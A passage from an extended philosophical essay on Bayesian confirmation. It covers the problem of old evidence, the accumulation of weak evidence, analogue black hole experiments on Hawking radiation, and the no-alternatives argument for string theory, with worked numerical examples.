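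The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds John Earman's example of a physics student. The first thing she hears about general relativity is that it explains Mercury's orbit, and she immediately trusts Newton's theory less. Garber's account doesn't fit her, because she had never heard of general relativity before and so was never uncertain whether it explained the orbit.

Colin Howson preferred to imagine that the scientist doesn't yet know the evidence. Ellery Eells objected that a person may be alive only because he once knew some fact, so without that knowledge he would now have no credences. Pregel (2023) points out that scientists may have done further experiments because of the old evidence, and nobody can reconstruct what they would have believed without it. He adds that Einstein's confidence rose while Einstein already knew about the anomaly, so imagining that he didn't know about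 it cannot solve the dynamic problem. Howson later argued that approaches like Garber's fail and that a straightforward Bayesian solution exists.

Fleisher suggests that people's beliefs come in fragments, which they use for different tasks. Someone may be unable to think of a country with three u's in its name, yet agree at once that Uruguay is one. In the same way, a physicist could assess general relativity with a fragment that leaves out what she believes about Mercury. Eva and Hartmann, who say that none of the earlier solutions is considered definitive, propose instead that old evidence confirms a theory when people become more confident that the theory is the only way to account for it.

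*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success*, a 2025 paper on scientific and criminal investigations, denies that there was ever a problem. In its example, John has won a lottery, and even someone who knows this can say that his win was very improbable if the lottery was fair. This seems right, and most people would judge the evidence from Mercury the same way. But that probability is no longer anyone's present degree of belief in John's win, so the definition of confirmation still needs to change. The paper also warns that people who build a theory to fit known facts may overestimate how strongly it predicts those facts.

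Brössel and Huber point out that the problem of old evidence doesn't arise for someone choosing an experiment, and they don't try to solve it. A result she is already certain of can't change her mind, so its value to her is zero, which is the value the definition gives. Anyone who thinks zero is the wrong answer must want to measure the support a theory already has, and that doesn't help in deciding what to test next. They conclude that Bayesians who take the problem seriously have given up the last use confirmation had.

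Bradley (2018), in *What Is Bayesian Confirmation for?*, replies that Bayesians can care about support from evidence they already have and from evidence they don't yet have. Before a die is thrown, we can say that an even number would confirm that it shows a six. If Bayesians cared only about support from known evidence, they would have to deny this until the die had landed. They can keep the usual definition for evidence they don't yet have and add a clause for evidence they do. Even if no such clause works, the usual definition still describes whether future results would confirm a theory. Bradley is clearly right on this point, and Brössel and Huber's argument about experiments fails.

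### Knowing the direction without the numbers

Bradley also answers the circularity argument by proposing that confirmation could depend on chances, which are features of the world, rather than on beliefs. If a machine is biased towards heads, the chance of heads is higher when the machine tosses a coin than when it doesn't, whatever anyone believes. Someone who knows this and learns that the machine will toss the next coin should become more confident of heads. In this case, the belief follows from the fact about confirmation.

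This works for coins, but it is hard to extend to general relativity, because no random process settled whether that theory is true or false. For such cases Bradley can appeal to evidential probability instead. He thinks there are good reasons to believe that evidential probability exists, and that the question is at worst open.

Another of his replies doesn't rely on chances. We often know which way evidence should move a person's credence without knowing her exact credences. Suppose we know only that a physicist gave general relativity a probability of 0.5 in 1918, and that Eddington's eclipse photographs confirmed the theory for her. We can tell that she should then think it more probable than not. Historians can make similar claims about a community whose members had different credences but agreed on the direction. The example is convincing partly because the physicist starts at 0.5.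 If she had started at 0.01, we would know only that she should end up above 0.01.

Finally, Bradley argues that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. In Hilary Putnam's example, the squareness of a peg explains why it doesn't fit a round hole better than a description of every molecule in the peg would. Suppose a physicist's confidence in H rose after she learned E, which was certain if H was true and had a probability of 0.25 if H was false. "E confirmed H" may explain the rise better than these figures do, since it would still be true if that probability had been 0.24 instead of 0.25. That may satisfy a historian who asks why physicists became more confident of general relativity, but to explain why they came to accept it, the historian needs to know how strong the evidence was, because a Bayes factor of 1.01 would have raised their confidence too.

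All three replies would apply just as well to evidence as weak as the white shoe in the raven paradox. They show that the concept of confirmation is useful, which is what Bradley set out to show, but not that a small rise in probability matters.

### Adding up weak evidence

Small rises matter when they add up. Suppose a theory has a prior of 0.001 and physicists make twenty independent observations, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5 in its favour. One observation alone would raise the theory's probability only to 0.0015. All twenty together multiply its odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and raise its probability to 0.77.

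| Observations | Combined Bayes factor | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 15 | 438 | 30% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 77% |
| 25 | 25,251 | 96% |

The second ten observations are no stronger than the first ten, but they make the theory more probable than not. Someone who stopped after the first ten might have thought the theory hopeless.

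A single observation of this strength can raise a theory's probability above 50% only if it was already above 40%. Twenty such observations can do so for any theory that started above 0.03%. Pieces of evidence that each provide only plain confirmation can therefore provide significant confirmation together. Dawid relies on this in his defence of untested theories. He concedes that none of his three arguments can be shown to be significant alone, but holds that two or three together can.

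Codebreakers at Bletchley Park added up weak evidence in this way during the Second World War. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used a unit called the deciban, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor, so that they could add scores instead of multiplying factors. Each of the twenty observations adds about 1.8 decibans, for a total of about 35.

The multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent, both given that the theory is true and given that it is false. If nineteen of them merely repeat the first, like newspapers that all print the same agency report, the probability stays near 0.0015. If the twenty observations come from four independent sources, the probability rises to about 0.005.

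Even a slight suspicion that the observations share a source can greatly weaken their combined support for the theory. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.6 if it is false, which gives the Bayes factor of 1.5. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a faulty instrument would have produced all twenty results in either case. The twenty results together then have a probability of about 13% if the theory is true and 1% if it is false. The combined Bayes factor falls from about 3,300 to 13, and the theory ends up with a probability of only 1.3%. As with the guesser who might be cheating, more results of the same kind would not help, because such evidence can't accumulate past a certain limit, but observations with a different instrument would.

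### When a small rise changes a decision

A small rise can matter by itself if it changes what someone should do. Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, ties the notion of evidence to decisions. Under his practical relevance principle, two pieces of evidence confirm a hypothesis equally if learning one instead of the other can make no difference to any decision that depends on the hypothesis. A decision depends on a hypothesis if the best action differs according to whether the hypothesis is true. Steel assumes, as Bayesians usually do, that people should choose the action with the highest expected utility:

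EU(a) = P(H) × U(a if H is true) + P(not-H) × U(a if H is false)

Suppose a company stores goods worth $200 million below an old dam. Moving them costs $1 million. Leaving them costs nothing if the dam holds and $200 million if it fails, so the company should move them if the probability of failure is above 0.5%.

The company's engineer puts this probability at 0.4%. The expected loss from leaving the goods is $800,000, so they should stay. Then an inspection finds a warning sign. A dam that is going to fail would show this sign 60% of the time and a sound dam 40%, so the Bayes factor is again 1.5. The probability of failure rises to 0.6% and the expected loss to $1.2 million. The company should now pay to move the goods, although the dam will almost certainly hold.

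We can use the same figures to calculate what the inspection was worth. Without it, the company would leave the goods where they were, at an expected cost of $800,000. With it, the company moves them only after a warning, which lowers the expected cost to about $721,000. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to about $79,000 for this rather unreliable inspection.

If the probability had started at 0.1%, the same warning would have raised it to only 0.15%, and the company should have left the goods where they were. A much larger rise, from 1% to 50%, would not have changed the decision either, because the company should already have moved the goods at 1%.

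Some decisions are a matter of degree, so a small rise in probability can change them. If an insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss, a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the probability of a failure that would cost $200 million adds $100,000 to the premium.

Steel argues that accepting a hypothesis can also count as a decision. He offers this as a reply to the objection that evidence is about what to believe and has nothing to do with warehouses, though he doubts that anyone can separate belief from practical decisions so cleanly. In Patrick Maher's theory of this kind, the utilities represent cognitive goals such as believing truths and avoiding errors. If accepting a false theory is nine times as bad as accepting a true one is good, and suspending judgement counts as zero, a person should accept a theory when its probability is above 0.9. A rise from 0.89 to 0.91 would then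 be enough to change whether the person should accept it.

For any two different probabilities, however close, some possible bet is worth taking at one and not at the other, so even the white shoe could in principle change a decision. It would matter to someone whose best choice changed at a probability of 0.50000001, but nobody faces such a choice. Whether a small rise matters in practice depends on where the probability started and where the relevant threshold lies, so it isn't enough to know that the evidence confirms the hypothesis. These examples therefore don't support the idea that Bayesians can do without absolute probabilities. Brössel and Huber can also still say that the decisions depend only on the probabilities, with no role for the concept of confirmation.

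### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

Scientists have to decide which theories to work on long before they know which to accept. They can pursue a theory, that is, develop and test it, without believing it. Suppose a funding agency thinks an approach to quantum gravity has a 1% chance of success, and values success at 80 times the cost of the research. The expected return is 0.8 times the cost, so the agency should not fund it. If new evidence raises the chance to 2%, the expected return becomes 1.6 times the cost and the project is worth funding, although it will very probably fail.

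This suggests a modest way to defend arguments for untested theories. Perhaps these arguments need only show that a theory is worth working on, and physicists can leave aside how probable it is. Dawid finds this defence inadequate.

Dawid grants that there are good reasons for working on a theory that are unrelated to whether it is viable. A young physicist may choose a popular theory because it offers better job prospects, or a new one because she could become a leader in the field. Physicists as a group may do well to develop an existing proposal before searching for others, or to begin with the easiest approach. But such reasons often conflict. Developing an existing proposal saves effort, but starting afresh can free people from unproductive habits of thought. Dawid also thinks these reasons are plausible only when the alternatives are about equally promising. If one approach is much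 more likely to be viable than another, the other's being easier may not be a good enough reason to choose it. He concludes that a strong commitment to working on a theory depends on having good reason to trust it.

The argument shows that decisions about pursuit depend on judgements of probability, but the probabilities need not be high. The agency was right to fund a project with a 2% chance of success. It could choose between two projects with the same costs and benefits by knowing only which was more likely to succeed. But it would need to estimate their chances of success to decide whether to fund either or look for a new idea. Dawid allows weak arguments some role here. A physicist with nothing better to go on may follow her sense that a theory is elegant, though she can't expect this to justify anyone else's trust in the theory.

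Dawid's other reason is that fundamental physics today aims at knowledge, not technology. He therefore considers it valuable in itself to know how likely a theory is to be viable. A medical researcher, by contrast, may care how likely an approach is to work only because this helps in finding a well-tested treatment. Knowing a theory's probability matters even more when a conclusive test may be more than a generation away, because a physicist may spend her whole career without one. A rise from 1% to 2% may give her a good reason to keep working on the theory, but it would still probably not be viable.

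## Evidence with a ceiling: analogue black holes

Weak evidence can add up to strong evidence, but sometimes no amount of it can raise a hypothesis's probability beyond a fixed level. This happens with laboratory experiments that imitate black holes. Physicists use them to study Hawking radiation, a faint glow that black holes should emit but nobody has observed.

### Why nobody has seen Hawking radiation

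In the mid-1970s Stephen Hawking calculated how quantum fields behave in the curved spacetime around a black hole, and found that the black hole should radiate like a warm body. In the popular picture, pairs of particles keep appearing in empty space and recombining, but near the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape, one particle of a pair may fall in while the other gets away. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, call this picture imprecise but good enough for discussing the evidence.

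The heavier a black hole is, the colder it should be. The ones astronomers can detect should be millions of times colder than the microwave radiation left over from the early universe, so their glow is too faint to pick out against it. Much smaller black holes would be hotter, but nobody has found one.

Physicists widely believe in Hawking radiation anyway, partly because they have derived it in many different ways. But Hawking's derivation has a weakness called the trans-Planckian problem. Gravity stretches waves as they climb away from the horizon. If we trace the radiation back to its origin, its wavelength shrinks below the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, where physicists expect Hawking's assumptions to fail. The physicist William Unruh asked whether anyone should trust a result that relies on "such absurd physical assumptions".

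### Black holes made of sound

Unruh also found a way to study the problem in a laboratory. In 1981 he described a fluid that speeds up until it flows faster than sound. Past that point, called the horizon, sound cannot travel back upstream, just as light cannot leave a black hole. He had earlier compared this to a fish screaming inside a waterfall, according to *What's so special about black hole simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2025). Physicists call such a system a dumb hole. Sound in it obeys equations of the same form as those for a field near a black hole, so Unruh could repeat Hawking's calculation for the fluid and predict that the horizon emits phonons, the smallest units of sound.

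The calculation for fluids has the same weak point, because it includes sound waves shorter than the distance between atoms, where the equations for a smooth fluid no longer hold. But experimenters can check whether the phonons appear anyway.

Analogue Hawking radiation in ordinary water is far too faint to detect at room temperature. In a doctoral thesis, Dardashti estimates that water flowing through a nozzle one millimetre in radius would have a Hawking temperature of about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Some experimenters instead study waves on the surface of flowing water, which reproduce the non-quantum aspects of the effect. Others use Bose–Einstein condensates, gases so cold that their atoms behave as a single quantum system.

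In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported seeing the quantum effect in a condensate. He measured correlations between partner phonons on the two sides of the horizon, which no outside observer could do at a real black hole. Others questioned the result. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) states in its final version, from 2019, that an uncontested and repeated demonstration of the full effect was still missing. It also quotes Steinhauer, who spoke of "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", and the physicist Daniel Harlow, who said that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

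### From the laboratory to the black hole

Two systems can obey similar equations without being otherwise connected, so the similarity alone doesn't make one evidence about the other. Dardashti's thesis gives an example in which there is a deeper connection. Gravity and the electric force both weaken with the square of the distance, partly because space has three dimensions. In four dimensions, both would weaken with the cube. Because both forces depend on the number of dimensions, someone who could measure only the electric force could still learn something about gravity.

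Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues propose a shared fact of this kind for Hawking radiation. Their argument uses four statements:

- X: physics at extremely high frequencies does not significantly affect Hawking radiation.
- M: Hawking's model describes black holes adequately.
- A: the corresponding model describes the laboratory system adequately.
- E: experimenters observe the radiation in the laboratory system.

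The main support for X is a 2005 calculation by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold. They showed that, under certain conditions, the unknown physics makes a negligible difference to the radiation in both fluids and black holes. Philosophers call this a universality argument, because it aims to show that an effect occurs in systems made of very different materials.

The paper represents the connections as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows mark direct probabilistic dependence. Arrows run from X to M, from X to A, and from A to E. No arrow connects the laboratory to the black hole, so E can affect the probability of M only by changing the probability of X.

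The paper's first theorem states that E plainly confirms M if four conditions hold:

- 0 < P(X) < 1
- P(M|X) > P(M|not-X)
- P(A|X) > P(A|not-X)
- P(E|A) > P(E|not-A)

To see why, start with the probability of M after the experiment:

P(M|E) = P(M|X) × P(X|E) + P(M|not-X) × P(not-X|E)

The prior of M has the same form, with P(X) in place of P(X|E). Subtracting it gives

P(M|E) − P(M) = [P(X|E) − P(X)] × [P(M|X) − P(M|not-X)]

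The first, third and fourth conditions make the first bracket positive, because radiation in the laboratory supports A, which supports X. The second condition makes the second bracket positive. If X made M less probable, the same observation would count against Hawking's model.

### The most that experiments can do

However many experiments succeed, the probability of X cannot exceed 1. The gain for M is therefore at most

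P(not-X) × [P(M|X) − P(M|not-X)]

Adding this to the prior of M gives P(M|X). Unlimited laboratory evidence can therefore make M as probable as it would be if X were certain, but no more so.

Suppose two physicists each give X a probability of 0.5. The first thinks M has a probability of 0.3 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false, so her prior for M is 0.2. The second gives M probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same two cases, so his prior is 0.5. Suppose also that each new kind of laboratory system shows the radiation, and that each success is 1.9 times as probable if X is true as if it is false, a figure from one of the paper's illustrations.

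| Successful experiments | Probability of X | M, first physicist | M, second physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Both physicists agree that every success plainly confirms Hawking's model. But the first physicist can never give it a probability above 0.3, so she will always think it is probably wrong. All the experiments together can multiply her odds for M by only about 1.7, which Jeffreys would have called barely worth mentioning. They can multiply the second physicist's odds by up to 9.

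They differ because laboratory experiments can remove doubts only about X. The first physicist suspects that Hawking's model fails for black holes in some other way, which experiments on fluids cannot test. A third physicist might have an even lower prior for M and still be easier to persuade. Suppose she gives X a probability of only 0.01, and M a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.01 if it is false. Her prior for M is below 2%, but eight successes would raise her probability for M above one half.

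The experiments could provide significant confirmation only if physicists agreed that M would be probable given X. The theorem guarantees plain confirmation without that agreement, so the experiments can be certain to confirm Hawking's model even when they cannot provide significant confirmation.

M may not even approach the ceiling. It does so only if the combined Bayes factor in favour of X grows without limit, and that won't happen if all the experiments might share the same flaw.

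The gain from an experiment also depends on how probable X was beforehand. Linnemann and Wüthrich say it is largest when X has a probability of one half, but this is not generally true. A result that is 9 times as probable if X is true as if X is false raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, but from 0.25 to 0.75, a gain of 0.5.

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues also advise experimenters to prefer systems whose physics they understand less well, such as superfluid helium-3 rather than a condensate. They reason that we learn less from a success if we were already confident of the laboratory model. This is right if we were confident of the model whether or not X is true, but the advice doesn't hold in general. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of showing the radiation if X is true and a 20% chance if X is false. A success is then 2.5 times as likely if X is true. If better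 theory raised these chances to 90% and 60%, this ratio would fall to 1.5. But if it raised only the first, to 90%, the ratio would rise to 4.5, although we would again be more confident of success.

### How much its defenders claim

The boldest claims came before the Bayesian analysis. In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2014, published in a journal in 2017), Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg argued that Hawking radiation "could be confirmed" if its counterpart appeared in diverse laboratory systems. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) quotes them as saying that such experiments can provide "a high degree of warrant" for Hawking radiation, and "much stronger support" than ordinary analogies.

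Their example of an ordinary analogy is the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets may be inhabited, since they resemble the Earth in orbiting the Sun and obeying the same law of gravitation. Paul Bartha has argued that such reasoning cannot confirm anything in the Bayesian sense, because people already know the similarities it relies on. This is a form of the problem of old evidence. Experiments on dumb holes don't face it in the same way, because nobody knows their results in advance. But new evidence about a fluid is not automatically evidence about a black hole, and the three philosophers accept that a further argument has to connect the two.

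The Bayesian paper, which they wrote with Stephan Hartmann, is more cautious. It concludes that under plausible priors even an enormous variety of successful experiments would not conclusively confirm Hawking radiation. Linnemann and Wüthrich read this as a retreat to merely incremental confirmation. But the paper denies only conclusive confirmation, and a ceiling of 0.9 would still allow a substantial posterior. Whether the ceiling is that high depends on P(M|X), which the theorem does not fix.

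Thébault's wording has changed too. Crowther and colleagues quote him as saying it is very plausible that such experiments could provide "conclusive, rather than merely incremental" support. Nappo and Cangiotti quote a version with "substantial" in place of "conclusive", though the theorem alone doesn't justify either word.

### Is the argument circular?

Crowther and colleagues reject analogue confirmation altogether. They argue that an experiment on a fluid can tell us about black holes only if Hawking's model applies to both, and that whether it applies to black holes is the question at issue. Physicists can test both a pendulum and an electrical circuit to check that they follow the same equations, but they cannot test the radiation of a black hole.

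The Bayesian version assumes less, since it requires only that X make M more probable, not that M be true or even probable. Crowther and colleagues reply that drawing an arrow from X to M already assumes a connection between black holes and the laboratory. They find it suspicious that continued work on fluids could make us ever more confident about black holes without anyone observing one.

Suppose that, as in the earlier example of general relativity and the number of stars, X merely joins two unrelated claims: that high-frequency physics is harmless in fluids and that it is harmless in black holes. Give each a probability of 0.7, so that X has a probability of 0.49. If experiments establish the claim about fluids, the probability of X rises to 0.7, but the probability of the claim about black holes stays at 0.7. The theorem doesn't apply here because the network is wrong. In that network,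 the laboratory result has no further bearing on M once we know X is false. But in this example, if X is false and the claim about fluids is true, the claim about black holes must be false.

So X has to describe something that fluids and black holes really have in common, just as gravity and electricity share three-dimensional space. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues accept that someone who doesn't believe any universality argument should get no confirmation from the experiments. The dispute is therefore about whether such an argument is believable. Crowther and colleagues point out that Unruh and Schützhold's argument assumes a preferred frame of reference at very small scales, contrary to relativity, and that experiments have made such a frame unlikely. A different universality argument might avoid this assumption.

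Another of their examples is less convincing. They imagine a dualist who doubts that being organized like a human brain is enough to make something conscious. Observing thousands of conscious humans should not persuade her that the population of China as a whole could be conscious, yet they suggest that the Bayesian argument would raise her confidence with each observation. It would not, because she expected humans to be conscious whether or not organization is enough, so the observations have a Bayes factor of 1 for her. Radiation from a dumb hole, however, would support X if it would be less likely were X false.

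In *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, Evans and Thébault (2019) defend analogue experiments by comparing them with research on stars. Light from the Sun's core travels only about a centimetre before it interacts with matter, so the light we see comes from the surface. Yet Evans and Thébault consider the theory of nuclear reactions in stars to have been well supported even before physicists detected neutrinos from the core. That support rested partly on laboratory measurements and on the assumption that nuclei in stars behave like nuclei on Earth.

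According to *Beyond the limits of analogue experiments*, this defence equates the worry about circularity with scepticism about induction in general, but one can trust that hydrogen nuclei behave alike everywhere and still doubt that a cold gas behaves like a black hole. Theories of stars also had to fit the observed lifetimes of stars and the abundances of elements in space, and nobody has comparable observations of Hawking radiation. The comparison with stars does show that we can have evidence about a process we can't observe directly.

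Nappo and Cangiotti make the same point with Galileo, who inferred that the Moon has mountains because the shadows on it resemble those of mountains on Earth. He had to assume that light also travels in straight lines on the Moon, which nobody had tested. If an untested assumption about the target were enough to prevent confirmation, his observations could not have supported his conclusion.

They nevertheless agree that the existing universality arguments don't justify strong claims. They think dumb holes provide limited support, through similarities to black holes that physicists can recognize without accepting Hawking's model. Both have a stable horizon, waves that cannot exceed a certain speed, and unknown or different physics at short wavelengths. If the short-wavelength physics doesn't spoil the effect in a fluid, we may become somewhat more confident that it doesn't in a black hole.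 Significant confirmation, they add, would have to come from elsewhere, such as direct observation. This seems the most defensible view of the present evidence, though it leaves unclear how much our confidence should increase.

### Would secure priors make the experiments redundant?

Linnemann and Wüthrich return to the dispute in their 2026 paper and present defenders with a dilemma. The conclusion depends heavily on the difference between P(M|X) and P(M|not-X). If only speculative theory supports that difference, their general thesis about insecure priors implies that the experiments do not confirm Hawking's model.

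Suppose instead that physicists had a well-tested theory of quantum gravity, T, which implied that black holes radiate. The priors would then be secure, but M would already be almost certain. The experiments could add only

P(M|E and T) − P(M|T)

which would be close to zero. Physicists would no longer need the experiments.

The philosopher Grace Field offers a possible way between these alternatives. According to Linnemann and Wüthrich, she rejects significant confirmation by analogue experiments but accepts that they could provide incremental confirmation if physicists had enough empirical information to support a universality argument. In *Putting theory in its place* (2021), Field argues that such an argument can be significantly relevant to a system only if we know enough about the structure of its microscopic physics or can test its large-scale behaviour. Linnemann and Wüthrich reply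 that physicists cannot test whether black holes radiate, and that knowing their microscopic physics would again make the experiments redundant.

But physicists might learn enough about the microscopic physics, without knowing all of it, to agree on the second physicist's conditional probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, while still giving X a probability of 0.5. The experiments could then raise the probability of M from 0.5 to 0.9. Dardashti's thesis anticipates the charge of redundancy with the example of gravity and electricity. Quantum field theory helps to explain why both forces weaken in the same way, although it does not unify them. Dardashti concedes that a single theory covering both systems would make the experiments unnecessary.

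So Linnemann and Wüthrich have not shown that secure priors must make the experiments redundant. Their stronger point is that nobody has yet found a satisfactory universality argument for black holes that doesn't require a full microscopic theory. Until someone does, physicists have little basis for agreeing on how high the ceiling is.

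## Failure to find alternatives as evidence for a theory

String theorists often call their theory "the only game in town". According to Dawid's no-alternatives argument, the theory is more likely to be viable because scientists have searched long and hard for another that solves the same problem and have found none.

A failed search for rivals to string theory can support the theory only indirectly, because string theory doesn't predict how well physicists will do at inventing rivals. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, compare this with the link between yellow fingers and heart disease. Yellow fingers don't damage the heart, but people who have them are more likely to smoke, and smokers are more likely to have heart disease. Similarly, a failed search makes it more probable that few alternatives exist, and a theory with few alternatives is more likely to be right.

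### The model and the theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned this reasoning into a Bayesian model with four variables:

- T: the theory is viable (their term is "empirically adequate").
- F: scientists have not found an alternative.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them.
- D: the difficulty of finding one, which also covers how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.

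An alternative has to meet scientists' theoretical requirements, fit the existing data, and make predictions that future experiments could distinguish from the original theory's. Versions of a theory that differ only in the value of some parameter count as one theory, because otherwise anyone could produce endless alternatives by slightly changing that value.

The model rests on five assumptions:

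1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists have found none doesn't change the probability that the theory is viable.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make failure more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be viable.
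5. The number of alternatives makes a difference somewhere. There are two possible numbers such that, with the smaller one, the theory is more likely to be viable and failure is more probable at some possible level of difficulty.

From these, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger prove that P(T|F) > P(T). To see why, write y_i for the probability that there are exactly i alternatives and d_j for the probability that the difficulty is at level j. Let t_i be the probability that the theory is viable if there are i alternatives, and f_ij the probability of failure if there are i alternatives and the difficulty is j. Then

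P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = the sum, over every j and every pair i < k, of d_j × y_i × y_k × (t_i − t_k) × (f_ij − f_kj)

Dividing this by P(F) gives the rise in the theory's probability. The fourth assumption ensures that the first bracket is never negative, and the third does the same for the second. The fifth ensures that at least one term is positive, so the theory's probability rises.

The second assumption is open to doubt, since a problem might be hard because it has few solutions. But *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need that assumption.

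The theorem holds even for a sceptic who thinks that every theory has infinitely many alternatives, unless she is certain of it. Dawid and colleagues think that only a dogmatist would be certain. They also show that someone can be 99% sure that a theory has few alternatives and still have an infinite expected number of them, if she spreads the remaining 1% over large enough numbers. Even then, she can be confident in the theory, because its probability of being viable depends mostly on the 99%.

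### When the problem may simply be hard

The theorem guarantees only plain confirmation. For example, a physicist might assign a probability of 0.05 to her theory having no alternatives and 0.95 to its having many. The theory is certain to be viable if there are no alternatives, and has a 0.05 chance of being viable if there are many. Her prior for viability is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.098.

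If there are no alternatives, the search is bound to fail. Suppose she thinks it would also have an 80% chance of failing if there were many. When it fails, her probability for viability rises from 0.098 to 0.109. If she instead thinks it would have only a 2% chance of failing if there were many, the same failure raises her probability to 0.74. The theorem applies in both cases. Her probability for viability ends up above one half only if she thinks the search had less than about a 6% chance of failing if there were many alternatives.

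Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failure to find alternatives also makes it more probable that the problem is too hard for current science, and may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. For example, suppose that nobody could find an alternative if the problem were too hard, and that otherwise physicists would have a 2% chance of missing all of the many alternatives.

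| Too hard, before the search | Too hard, after it fails | Theory viable, after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 13% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 62% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 98% | 0.11 |

A 10% suspicion that the problem is too hard more than halves the final probability in this example. Searching for longer hardly helps, because if the problem is too hard, no search will find a rival. A physicist who starts with that suspicion can never get above 0.38, however long the search lasts.

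The strength of the evidence also depends on how seriously physicists looked for alternatives. If only a few tried for a year or two, they would probably have failed however many alternatives there were. Dardashti and Hartmann point out that a failed search is informative only if the community has really explored the range of possible theories. They add that physicists do not commonly set out to develop many alternative theories, and may have to start doing so if they want to use the argument.

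### Does the argument need contrived priors?

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the model cannot guarantee more than negligible confirmation. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, takes the objection to be that the argument yields significant confirmation only if someone implausibly tunes, or "gerrymanders", the priors over the number of alternatives. He replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

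Menon is right about the guarantee, as the rise from 0.098 to 0.109 shows. I am less sure whether a large rise needs contrived priors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory has zero, three or a hundred alternatives, and that the theory and each of its alternatives are equally likely to be the viable one. Physicists would have a 70% chance of missing all three alternatives, but only a 2% chance of missing all hundred.

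| Prior for none | Prior for three | Prior for a hundred | Viable, before | Viable, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The top row looks contrived. It gives a large rise in the theory's probability only because it rules out there being just a few alternatives, which physicists could easily have missed. Someone who thinks it quite likely that there are three alternatives gets a modest rise or almost none.

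However, a large rise doesn't require a gap in the prior. Suppose that every number of alternatives from 0 to 99 is equally probable, and that physicists have a 50% chance of missing each alternative, independently of the others. A failed search then raises the theory's probability from 0.05 to 0.69. If the chance of missing each alternative is 90%, the probability rises only to 0.26, and if it is 99%, only to 0.07. The prior isn't contrived, and it is the same in all three cases, so the difference in the size of the rise is due to how good physicists are at finding alternatives.

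The figure of 0.69 also depends on physicists missing alternatives independently. If there is a 10% chance that one common obstacle, such as missing mathematics, would hide all the alternatives, the figure drops to 0.15. Dawid's appeal to successful fields therefore has to show that a small number of alternatives is plausible and also give some reason to think that physicists would have found the alternatives if they existed.

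### Why fewer alternatives should help

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s No Alternatives Argument*, challenges the fourth assumption, which links viability to the number of alternatives. He argues that it begs the question against empiricists, who think that only evidence about the things a theory describes can support it. He considers two ways to justify the link. One takes the fact that scientists settled on a theory as evidence in its favour, but this already assumes that non-empirical evidence counts. The other gives every possible theory an equal chance, like tickets in a lottery, although scientists know a great deal about their own theory and nothing about the ones nobody has thought of.

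A simpler justification needs neither. If some theory that meets the scientists' requirements is viable, and only one theory meets them, then that theory is viable. The premise that at least one theory is viable is questionable when the requirements are in doubt, though Dardashti and Hartmann call it innocuous. Nineteenth-century physicists who insisted that light must travel through an ether could have searched forever without finding Einstein's theory, because it didn't meet their requirement.

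Suppose the physicist in the first example thinks there is only a 50% chance that her field's requirements are right, and that no theory meeting them is viable if they are wrong. Suppose also that the search has no bearing on whether they are right. All her probabilities for viability are then halved, so the favourable case ends at 0.37 instead of 0.74. Even a proof that no alternative meets the requirements would raise the probability only to 0.5. Analogue experiments face the same kind of ceiling. Mistaken requirements could also be unusually hard to satisfy. A shortage of alternatives might then be a sign that the requirements are wrong, and the fourth assumption could fail.

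van Basshuysen offers a counterexample of his own, but it doesn't work. Ten hypotheses each have a probability of 0.1, and a background hypothesis is true if any of the first five is. Learning that the first is false raises each of the others to 1/9 and lowers the background hypothesis from 1/2 to 4/9. He then treats the lower probability of the background hypothesis as a further piece of evidence, and uses it to push the second to fifth hypotheses down to about 0.099, slightly below where they started. But that drop is merely a consequence of ruling out the first hypothesis, so he has counted the same information twice.

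### Two further arguments

Dawid accepts that a failed search is not significant evidence by itself, and he combines it with two other arguments.

The meta-inductive argument relies on a field's track record. If theories that met certain conditions have usually proved viable when physicists tested them, a new theory that meets the same conditions is more likely to be viable too. As in the no-miracles argument, past success needs an explanation. If each of those theories had had many alternatives, scientists would seldom have found the viable one.

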